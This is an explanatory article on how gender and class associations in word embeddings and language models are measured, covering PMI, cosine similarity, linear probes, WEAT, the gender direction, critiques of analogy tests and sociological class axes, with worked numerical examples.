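# Gender and class associations in language models: how they are measured and whether they can be separated from the training data

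## What it means for a model to encode gender or class

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers make one by running a neural network, which consists of many connected units that do simple arithmetic, over billions of words and adjusting its weights (the numbers that govern the arithmetic) whenever its prediction is wrong. This stage is called pretraining. Later stages, together known as post-training, turn the result into an assistant that follows instructions. The weights can encode anything that helps predict the next word, including grammar, facts and the habits of the people who wrote the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "The professor said that", followed by "he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors only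 with male pronouns.

Researchers call such a link an association. Gender associations tie occupations, adjectives or names to women or men, and class associations tie them to wealth or poverty, schooling, or kinds of work. Models learn both from text that people wrote, which raises the question of how far the associations can be separated from that text. The answer depends on what it means for a link to be "in" a model, which is defined in terms of lists of numbers.

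### From words to vectors

A neural network does arithmetic, so each word has to enter it as numbers. A list of numbers is a vector, and the vectors a model computes for words, sentences or positions in a conversation are its representations. The simplest kind comes from counting. Choose a window, say four words to either side, and count how often other words fall inside it. Here are invented counts for three occupations:

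| | "she" | "he" | "hospital" | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| surgeon | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| plumber | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| total | 60 | 140 | 100 | 300 |

Each cell is a co-occurrence count, and each row is already a vector: "nurse" is (40, 10, 50). Raw counts can mislead, since common words turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

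PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

"Nurse" with "she" makes up 40 of the 300 counts, or 0.133, compared with 1/3 × 60/300, or 0.067, if the two words were independent. The ratio is 2, so the PMI is 1. "Surgeon" occurs with "she" at half the chance rate, which gives a PMI of −1. "Surgeon" occurs four times as often with "he" as with "she", yet its PMI with "he" is −0.22, slightly below chance, because "plumber" raises the overall frequency of "he". This happens because PMI compares each pair with the average of one particular corpus (body of text), which need not be evenly split between "he" and "she". The textbook's appendix, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, notes that very rare words tend to have inflated values, and that researchers often replace negative values with zero because they are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous.

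Count vectors for a real vocabulary have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Word2vec, a program from 2013, produces shorter vectors. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the program gives every word a random vector, then works through the text, shifting each word's vector towards those of its neighbours and away from those of randomly drawn words. The finished vectors usually have between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and no single number stands for something like "hospital", as an entry in a count vector can. Words with similar neighbours still end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur together. "Nurse" could therefore move closer to "woman" because both appear near words such as "caring" or "maternity". Counting direct co-occurrences will miss associations formed this way.

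Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, which works poorly for a word like "it", whose meaning depends on the sentence. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but changing "tired" to "wide" makes it refer to the road. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute a new vector for every position in the text. They first split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or more. In each layer, attention scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the earlier positions' information to the current vector. A second step transforms the result and passes it to the next layer.

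A transformer computes a separate vector for each occurrence of "nurse" at each layer. Most current models also process text strictly from left to right, so in "The nurse picked up his coat", the vector at "nurse" contains no information from "his", but the vector at "coat" can. A claim that a model represents someone's gender therefore needs to specify the layer and the position.

### Similarity, directions and probes

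The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the table, "nurse" and "surgeon" have a cosine of 3,300/4,200, or 0.79. The cosine is 0.63 for "surgeon" and "plumber" and 0.22 for "nurse" and "plumber". The two hospital jobs are the closest pair even though their pronoun counts are reversed, because cosine combines all the vectors' dimensions into one number.

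To isolate gender, researchers look for a direction in the space along which gender varies. In the toy table the obvious choice is (1, −1, 0), which adds the "she" entry, subtracts the "he" entry and leaves out "hospital". Its dot product with "nurse" is 30, with "surgeon" −30 and with "plumber" −80. In word2vec's space, where the entries have no labels, researchers can subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "woman" and average the differences over several such pairs. The same idea underlies the well-known example in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

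The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that attributes lie along lines. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, which covers all or nearly all features. Measuring gender this way requires only the weak version. Removing gender cleanly also requires its direction to be perpendicular to the directions for everything else, so that changing one doesn't change the others.

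A linear probe finds a direction from labelled examples. It is a small classifier, separate from the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives its form as

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the representation, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits to the labels, and g here squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose someone trains a probe to tell words like "mother" from words like "father" and it settles on W = (0.05, −0.05, 0) and b = 0. Applied to the table, it returns 0.82 for "nurse" and 0.18 for "surgeon". Now suppose that most of the female examples happened to come from hospitals, and training produced (0.03, −0.03, 0.02) instead. "Surgeon" rises to 0.52 and falls just on the female side, purely because of the hospital. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this contamination in directions that researchers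 recover from a limited set of contrasting examples.

Probes are often scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a probe gives three sentences about women scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three about men 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the woman's sentence scores higher in eight of the nine woman–man pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe whose scores are all far too high can still reach 1.0.

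A high AUC shows that a probe can read the information from the model's representation, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never use. A more complex probe makes this problem worse because, according to a concern cited in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), it may infer features that the network itself does not use. This is one reason researchers favour linear probes.

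To test whether a model uses the gender or class information it encodes, researchers change its activations while it runs and watch the output. Steering, one of these activation interventions, adds a direction to the activations. For example, adding (−15, 15, 0) to "nurse" gives (25, 25, 50), which is as close to "he" as to "she". *From Weights to Activations* (2026) stresses that steering changes behaviour without updating the weights. Patching, as course slides from Wellesley College define it, replaces chosen activations with another vector to see whether the prediction changes. Researchers might copy activations from a run on "The man is nice, isn't" into a run on "The woman is nice, isn't" and check whether the prediction changes from "she" to "he". Ablation switches off parts of the network, often by setting their output to zero.

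### Four things called bias

Authors use "bias" for at least four different things, and much confusion follows from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, so a model that continues "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" is using English correctly. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) contrast this with stereotypical gender, where a model also continues the same sentence about a nurse with "she", although the word "nurse" doesn't specify a gender. Names fall between the two. Veloso and Schütze classify them as factual gender but acknowledge that the gender inferred from a name can be wrong.

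Other associations match real workforce statistics. Suppose women hold 80 percent of the jobs in some occupation and a model, choosing between two pronouns, gives "she" a probability of 0.8. That figure describes the occupation accurately, but it becomes a stereotype when it determines the gender of a particular person. This can easily happen in ordinary text generation, because a program that always picks the most likely word will write "she" 100 percent of the time rather than 80 percent.

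An association can also exceed the statistics, as when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.95. Whether it does can depend on whether the model is compared with its training text or with the workforce. If women make up 60 percent of the mentions of that job in the training text and 80 percent of the workers, a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.70 overstates the share in the text but understates the share in the workforce. Jurafsky and Martin use the term "bias amplification" for cases where gendered terms become more gendered in the vectors than they were in the text. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses real-world figures as the baseline, and for class it compares the shares of upper-, middle- and lower-class people in models' answers with real-world shares.

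A model can also treat groups unequally in a task, as when a program that ranks job applications passes over qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Jurafsky and Martin call the unfair distribution of jobs or credit an allocational harm, and distinguish it from representational harm, in which a system demeans or ignores a group.

The two families of measurement are usually called intrinsic and extrinsic. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) defines intrinsic measures as summaries of the vectors' geometry, and extrinsic measures as gaps in an application's performance between groups, such as different false negative rates for women and men. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to models whose vectors depend on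 context.

The toy table shows why the two can differ. A program that sorts job adverts by the "hospital" entry alone treats "nurse" and "surgeon" identically, however far apart they lie on the gender line. Conversely, a program with no access to the gender line can still disadvantage women if it marks down career breaks. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, also object that earlier studies mostly compared an intrinsic measure of one bias with an extrinsic measure of another. Geometry alone cannot separate facts from stereotypes either. "Mother" and "nurse" may both lie on the female side of the line, and only someone who knows English can tell which word is female by definition.

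### Why class is harder to measure

English text marks gender very often, through the pronouns "she" and "he" and through pairs such as "aunt" and "uncle", which differ in little besides gender. Class, which researchers in language technology have studied far less, has no pronouns. A few words, such as "pauper" and "millionaire", include class in their meaning, but a writer can describe a person for pages without using one.

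Class is also a matter of degree, and people disagree about how to divide it. Some schemes have three classes and others split blue-collar from white-collar work, while the Great British Class Survey has seven, from an elite down to a "precariat". Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, list income, education and occupation as the most widely used objective measures. Researchers also measure subjective class by asking people to place themselves on a ladder. Cercas Curry and colleagues count at least four questions for a careful measurement of class, compared with one for gender. *SocioEval* (2026), a test of class bias in language models, adds living standards to these markers.

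Measures of class such as wealth and education can rank the same people differently. A plumber who left school at sixteen may own three houses, while a lecturer with a doctorate may rent a room and work on short contracts. A class direction built from "rich" and "poor" would place the plumber higher, and one built from "educated" and "uneducated" would place the lecturer higher. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a result for one is not evidence about the other.

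Most studies of gender in language models test whether the model links gender to occupation, but occupation is also a common proxy for class. If a study defines class by occupation and then finds that a model links the two, part of the finding is true by construction. The proxy also works less well for women. Cercas Curry and colleagues note that feminist scholars have criticised the heavy reliance on income and occupation because of how it interacts with norms such as the expectation that women be homemakers. A model's gender associations can be compared with the share of women in each job, but there is no single official figure for a job's class, so researchers must first choose between its wages, its prestige and the schooling it requires.

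### Three meanings of "separated from the training data"

Saying that a model encodes gender or class can mean that an association in the model can be traced to particular texts. To trace it, researchers may count how often words appear together in the training data, or use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example were missing or had less weight. Tracing succeeds if a model trained without the identified documents shows a clearly weaker association than one trained without the same number of randomly chosen documents.

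It can also mean changing the association by editing the training texts, for example by swapping the pronouns, and retraining the model. This succeeds if the association shifts in the direction expected from the edit, and by more than it differs between two training runs on identical text.

Separating an association from the training data can also mean deleting it from a finished model. Concept erasure methods transform the model's representations so that no probe of a given kind can predict the chosen attribute from them. Ablation is another method. Deletion succeeds if it removes the association from both the representations and the model's behaviour but leaves the rest intact, including the knowledge that an uncle is a man.

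Success at tracing an association to training documents, changing it by rewriting the corpus, or deleting it from the network doesn't guarantee success at the others. A tracing method may correctly identify a thousand influential documents, but removing them will barely matter if the corpus holds a million similar ones. Rewriting the whole corpus can shift an association even when no single document was responsible for it. Deletion requires knowing where in the network the association is stored, but not which texts produced it, and it is difficult when the same weights encode both the stereotype and the fact.

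## Gender associations in word vectors: the Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists were measuring gender associations in people long before researchers looked for them in word vectors. Their best-known tool is the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from 1998, in which participants sort words into categories as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round of the gender–career version, male names share a key with career words such as "salary", and female names share the other key with family words such as "wedding". In another round, the names swap keys. People are faster on average in the first arrangement, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people associate men with careers and women with families.

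In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) used the psychologists' word lists but measured cosine similarity between word vectors instead of participants' reaction times. Because they borrowed the lists, they could not pick words to suit the result.

### From reaction times to cosines

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT ("embedding" is another name for a word vector), needs four lists. Two contain target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words. The other two contain attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. Each target word w has a differential association:

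s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If A is the male list, a positive s means that the word leans male. The effect size d compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is an example with four target words and invented cosines:

| | "he" | "man" | "she" | "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
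| physics | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| chemistry | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| dance | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| poetry | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.08 |

For "physics", the male cosines average 0.28 and the female ones 0.18, so s is 0.10. The average s is 0.07 for the science words and −0.05 for the arts words, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.067, so d is 1.79. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in the preprint of the same work that the highest possible d is 2.

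The large effect size of 1.79 shows that the two lists separate cleanly, but it doesn't show how strongly any word leans. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so d would still be 1.79 if every s were a hundred times smaller. It would also be 1.79 if every s were 0.12 lower, although all four words, including "physics", would then lean female. The effect size therefore doesn't show whether the lists lean in opposite directions or in the same direction by different amounts.

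WEAT uses a permutation test to check whether a result could be due to chance. The test assigns the target words to two new lists of equal size in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original. Four words can be assigned to the two lists in six ways, and only the original assignment reaches 0.12, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, which is far from significant despite the near-maximal effect size. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 assignments, so much smaller p-values are possible. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect size alone may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed, so researchers report the p-value with it.

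### What the vectors contained

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to ready-made vectors from GloVe, a program that, like word2vec, produces one fixed vector per word. Its training text was a crawl of the web containing 840 billion tokens. They began with an association that worries nobody, between flowers and pleasant words and between insects and unpleasant ones, and found an effect size of 1.50. They then ran three gender tests, and repeated everything on word2vec vectors from Google News:

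| Targets | Attributes | People (participants) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male vs female names | career vs family | 0.72 (39,000) | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| maths vs arts | male vs female words | 0.82 (28,000) | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| science vs arts | male vs female words | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 | 1.24 |

All six vector results had p-values below 0.03. The columns are not comparable, so the first row does not show that text is more than twice as biased as people. The spread in the denominator comes from differences between people in the IAT and between words in WEAT. Caliskan and colleagues make the same point and add that people who write on the web don't represent any one population.

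None of the ten tests concerned class. However, the words in the career list ("executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career") describe white-collar work fairly well. Part of the 1.81 may therefore reflect a link between men and well-paid office jobs in particular, which the test cannot separate from a link between men and paid work in general.

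A second method scores one word at a time, dividing s by the standard deviation of that word's own cosines, and compares the scores with employment and census data. "Physics" in the example gets 0.10/0.054, or 1.86. Caliskan and colleagues computed this score for 50 occupations and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2015. For names that both women and men have, such as Taylor or Casey, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

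The 0.90 is at the high end of what researchers have found. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, compared 62 occupations with British employment figures, using GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and newswire, and got 0.57. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports 0.50 for Garg and colleagues' work on Google News vectors. The choice of occupations probably accounts for some of the difference. Caliskan and colleagues needed single words, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped jobs they could not shorten this way. The corpus also matters. In Sutton and colleagues' vectors, "secretary" was among the most male occupations, presumably because newswire often mentions cabinet secretaries.

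Even a correlation of 0.90 does not show whether the vectors exaggerate gender differences between occupations, because doubling every occupation's score would leave the correlation unchanged. It also does not prove that the vectors reflect the workforce itself. Most nurses are women and most people think of nurses as women, so text that reflected only the stereotype would produce much the same correlation as text that reflected only the facts.

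Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", some harmless (about insects), some troubling (about race and gender) and some that simply reflect the facts (about who holds which job). They proposed using the test on the writings of past populations, who can't be tested directly. They also proposed a new null hypothesis for research on prejudice, that a prejudiced decision only repeats patterns people absorb with their language. Researchers would have to rule this out before explaining the decision by institutions or intentions. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* compared populations by translating the gender word lists and applying them to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. It found stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries.

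GloVe learns only from text, so the results show that text alone is enough to produce these associations, but not which texts are responsible.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took a geometric approach to the same problem. Using word2vec vectors trained on Google News, they subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. The ten differences would be identical if the words in each pair differed only in gender, but they point in somewhat different directions, partly because words have other uses ("man the station", "to grandfather a regulation"). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore ran a principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies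 most. One line accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any single line does for ten random vectors. They used a vector of length 1 along this line as the gender direction g.

An occupation's position on the line is the cosine between its vector and g. WEAT's word score turns out to be nearly the same thing. With all vectors at length 1,

s(w, A, B) = w · (mean of the vectors in A − mean of the vectors in B)

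so s is also a projection onto a gender direction, one that comes from averaging word lists instead of from principal components, with a length that depends on the lists. Criticism of how one measure chooses its words will usually apply to the other.

The occupations furthest towards "she" on the line from "he" to "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé and philosopher. Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten US crowd workers rate each occupation as stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions on the line. Positions in the Google News vectors had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those in GloVe vectors trained on web text, so the pattern was not specific to one corpus or program.

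Word vectors also avoid a problem with counting neighbouring words. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what they find surprising, so counting would make nursing look like a man's job. In the vectors, "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male".

Gender is a small part of what the vector for a typical occupation encodes. Averaged over 327 occupations, the absolute cosine with the gender direction g was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues considered substantial. A randomly oriented vector in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The gender component is not just noise, however, because it agrees with the crowd ratings.

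The line also mixes definitions with stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected words that crowd workers considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words they considered stereotypes, such as "sewing", and sorted both kinds by whether they were closer to "she" or "he". This put 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotypical ones on the expected side. With "Mary" and "John" instead, the figures were 75 and 87 percent. The word "male" falls on the female side of the line's midpoint, so the midpoint isn't neutral either. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason. They built the direction to remove it from words like "receptionist" while keeping it in words like "queen".

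Gender can also affect the distance between two words that seem neutral. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football" in these vectors. When Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender component from "receptionist" and "softball", the similarity between the two fell by 67 percent.

### The trouble with the analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues' title made word vectors famous outside the field. An analogy program receives three words, such as "man", "doctor" and "woman", and searches the vocabulary for the word d with the highest value of

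cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, doctor)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code for solving analogies excludes the three input words from the possible answers, so it could never return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the vectors contained. When they removed this restriction, the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "doctor", and the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

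This doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. Without the ban on returning input words, the arithmetic tends to return one of them whatever the subject. For example, "man is to king as woman is to" produces "king". Accuracy on a standard set of analogies, mostly unrelated to gender stereotypes, dropped from 74 to 21 percent when the ban was lifted. An answer of "doctor" without the ban is therefore as uninformative as an answer of "nurse" with it.

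Bolukbasi and colleagues also used their own generator, which takes only "she" and "he" and looks for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to the difference between those two. Crowd workers judged 29 of its first 150 pairs to be stereotypes and 72 to be appropriate, like queen–king. This method leaves less room for choosing loaded questions, but it cannot pair a word with itself either, and its results depend heavily on two settings. One limits the vocabulary to the 50,000 most frequent words, and the other caps the distance between the two words in a pair. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", Nissim and colleagues obtained "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a vocabulary of 25,000, "gynecologist" with 100,000, and "doctors" with the original vocabulary and a lower distance cap. The original settings excluded "gynecologist" because it ranks 51,839th in frequency.

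Researchers' expectations can also distort what they report. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial bias in which Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their query backwards and still found an offensive analogy to report among the top answers.

These objections mostly don't apply to WEAT or the gender direction, because neither involves searching for the highest-scoring word. Nissim and colleagues accept that the vectors contain human biases, but argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

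### How much the score depends on the set-up

A measure of gender bias is of little use if its results change with details unrelated to gender. In *Taking a Step Back*, Van der Wal (2026) treats bias as something researchers cannot observe directly and borrows checks from psychological testing, such as whether a parallel version of a test gives the same result.

WEAT does worst on this check when the word lists change. Sutton and colleagues first reproduced the career–family result with the original eight names per gender, then switched to a much longer list of baby names, and the gap nearly disappeared. The longer list must include many rare names with less reliable vectors, which may explain some of the change, but a result that depends on names such as John, Paul, Amy and Joan is weaker than it first looked. *A World Full of Stereotypes?* found an even starker change when it tested whether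 Italian vectors link local and foreign names to pleasant and unpleasant words, using several translations of one adjective. The effect size was 1.18 with "fantastico" but 0.31 with the feminine form, "fantastica". Both results were statistically significant, so the p-values did not reveal how much the effect size depended on the choice of word.

A word on the test's lists can also have associations unrelated to its category. "Business" is on the career list, but Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues found in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* that it is closer to "family" than to "career" in one set of GloVe vectors, probably because of the phrase "family business". They also summarise work by Zhang and colleagues in which a word and its plural could be associated with opposite genders.

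Some findings hold up when the word lists change slightly. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* compared words for people in general with words for women and men, then repeated every analysis with one word left out at a time, and the results stayed similar. No single word drives the finding, but this check can't reveal a bias that the whole list shares, or one that nobody thought to test for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never thinks of testing for caste, and proposes generating the tests automatically from the vectors.

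The effect of word frequency is less clear. When Caliskan and colleagues moved from the web vectors to Google News, a smaller corpus in which many names are rare, the gender results barely changed. But the effect size for European-American and African-American names fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the one for young and old people's names fell from 1.21 to −0.08. The two sets of vectors also differ in genre and training method, so rarity is only one possible cause. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, found that words associated with men and words associated with women differ in frequency. If vectors also encode how common a word is, some of the apparent gender association could reflect frequency, because WEAT does not match its word lists for frequency. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that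 WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

Results also vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Word2vec starts from random vectors, so two runs on identical text with different seeds produce different vectors. Nissim and colleagues looked up the analogies of Manzini and colleagues in five sets of vectors that differed only in the seed, and one offensive answer had an average rank of 1.6. Ranks are whole numbers, so the answer's rank must have differed between runs. WEAT's p-value doesn't account for this variation, because the permutation test reshuffles words within one finished set of vectors, so even a result with a p-value of 0.001 could change after retraining.

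### Sentences and context

WEAT needs one vector per word, but transformers compute a new vector each time a word occurs. The simplest solution is to write a context for the word. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which May and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts each word into a bland template such as "This is a nurse", takes the model's vector for the whole sentence, and applies the WEAT formula unchanged. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a related test by Kurita and colleagues, which also builds its sentences from templates.

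*The Moral Choice Machine* found the familiar gender pattern by inserting occupations into question-and-answer templates. Receptionist (0.82) and nurse (0.72) scored as female, and president (−0.58) and plumber (−0.58) as male. The most female occupation was "waitress" (0.84), which is female by definition, so this list, too, mixes facts with stereotypes.

Using a template adds another choice to a test whose results already depended on the researchers' choices, and few people write sentences like "This is a nurse". The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan published in 2021, instead collects real sentences containing each word. It draws one occurrence of every word at random, computes the WEAT effect size, repeats this many times, and combines the results with the statistics that medical researchers use to pool trials. This produces a distribution of effect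 sizes, which suits a model whose vector for "nurse" may have a different gender association in a hospital report than in a romance novel. The distribution still depends on which collection of sentences the researchers sampled.

### Comparing models with people

Caliskan and colleagues showed that vectors and people have associations in the same direction, but they did not test whether the vectors predict how people behave. Bhatia and Walasek tested this in 2023 and, as Porshnev and colleagues report, found a correlation of 0.36 between WEAT scores and human IAT data. The correlation rose to 0.51 with a model that also accounted for how positive or negative people find each word.

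Porshnev and colleagues ran a much larger comparison for the gender–career test. They took the reaction times of 802,070 people in the United States and Britain between 2005 and 2021, and computed distances between the test's words in 675 variants of 25 models. The models ranged from simple co-occurrence counts to large language models of the Llama and Mistral families. They then tested whether each variant's distances improved a prediction of average reaction times that already used the participants' country and the words' frequency and length. The distances improved the prediction for a little under half of the variants.

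The large models had the highest average correlation, at 0.46 against about 0.2 for the other families. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did best, at 0.66. But a word2vec model trained on just 200 million words of British television subtitles reached 0.60 and improved the prediction slightly more than any large model did.

Those figures are absolute values, and some of the signs were unexpected. People should respond faster to words that are closer together in a model. Most of the older models fit this pattern, but in the large language models and GloVe, smaller distances went with slower responses. Porshnev and colleagues considered whether post-training had altered the large models' associations, but rejected this as the main cause because GloVe has no post-training. They also found that the large models separate people's names sharply from ordinary nouns, and that participants respond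 faster to names. But names also had the smaller distances in the large models, which should make the correlation positive, so the reversal remains unexplained. In one Llama 2 variant, the correlation between distance and whether a word was a name or a noun was 0.82, and the baseline prediction didn't include that distinction. Some of the large models' apparent success at predicting a gender bias may therefore come from distinguishing names such as "Rebecca" from nouns such as "salary".

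## Class in word vectors: the cultural dimensions of Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans

Few researchers in language technology have studied class. Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "social class", "income" and "socio-economic". Of the 78 papers they found, only 20 did more than mention the subject in passing. Most of these used one or two proxies for class, usually income or education, and one used restaurant prices. The majority studied how language varies with people's income or class. Only one, a study of caste and occupation, was about bias.

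The most detailed work on class in word vectors comes from sociology. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) used word vectors to trace what class meant to American writers over the twentieth century. They saw little reason to remove the associations, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had wanted to do, because the associations were their data.

### Building the axes

The method resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction, with a plain average in place of the principal component analysis. Kozlowski and colleagues chose pairs of opposites such as rich–poor and luxury–cheap, subtracted the second word's vector from the first, and averaged the differences:

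axis = mean of (p₁ − p₂) over all pairs (p₁, p₂)

A word's position is again the cosine between its vector and the axis. Here is an example with invented vectors of two numbers each, all of length 1:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| rich | (0.80, 0.60) |
| poor | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| luxury | (0.96, 0.28) |
| cheap | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| tennis | (0.60, 0.80) |
| baseball | (0.28, 0.96) |
| boxing | (0.00, 1.00) |

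"Rich" minus "poor" is (1.40, −0.20), and "luxury" minus "cheap" is (1.24, −0.68). The axis is the average of the two, (1.32, −0.44), and has a length of 1.39. The dot product of "tennis" with this axis is 0.60 × 1.32 − 0.80 × 0.44, which is 0.44, and dividing by 1.39 gives a position of 0.32. "Boxing" is at −0.32 and "baseball" is at −0.04.

The real vectors put the sports in a similar order. "Golf", "tennis" and "volleyball" fall on the rich side, "boxing" and "camping" on the poor side, and "baseball" and "basketball" close to zero. In word2vec vectors from Google News, adding "affluence" to "hockey" and subtracting "poverty" gives a vector close to "lacrosse".

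For affluence, Kozlowski and colleagues collected 42 pairs from five thesauri, two of them from the early 1900s so that the list would also suit old books. Sociologists disagree about what class consists of, so they built four more class axes in the same way, and added morality and gender because theorists have often tied both to class:

| Axis | What it is meant to capture | Example pairs |
|---|---|---|
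| affluence | wealth | rich–poor, opulent–indigent |
| employment | owning a business or working for one | employer–employee, capitalist–proletarian |
| status | social esteem | prestigious–unprestigious, eminent–mundane |
| education | schooling | educated–uneducated, literate–illiterate |
| cultivation | refined taste and manners | cultured–uncultured, polite–rude |
| morality | virtue | good–evil, honest–dishonest |
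| gender | masculinity and femininity | man–woman, he–she |

Every word has a position on all seven axes. The axes are also vectors, so any two of them have a cosine, which should be near zero if the two axes are unrelated.

### Checking the axes against people's judgements

Kozlowski and colleagues surveyed 398 people in the United States in 2016 and 2017 to find out whether the positions match what people think. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Respondents rated 59 items from seven domains: occupations, food, clothing, vehicles, music, sports and first names. For example, they rated a steak on a scale from 0, "very working class", to 100, "very upper class", and answered similar questions about gender and race. About half the respondents had a university degree, compared with under a third of the census sample, so the researchers weighted the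 answers by education, sex and race. A later study has reused the survey on chat models.

They then correlated the average ratings with the items' positions on the affluence, gender and race axes in three sets of vectors:

| Vectors | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 (word2vec) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News (word2vec) | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| web pages (GloVe) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

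The class axis matches the ratings clearly less well than the gender axis does. In the Google News vectors, the class axis accounts for 34 percent of the variation in the ratings and the gender axis for 77 percent (the squared correlations). The race results vary much more between corpora, and one likely reason is that "black" and "white" are also colours.

The shortfall for class may arise partly because the survey's scale ran from working class to upper class, while the axis runs from poor to rich. A working-class plumber, for example, may be well off.

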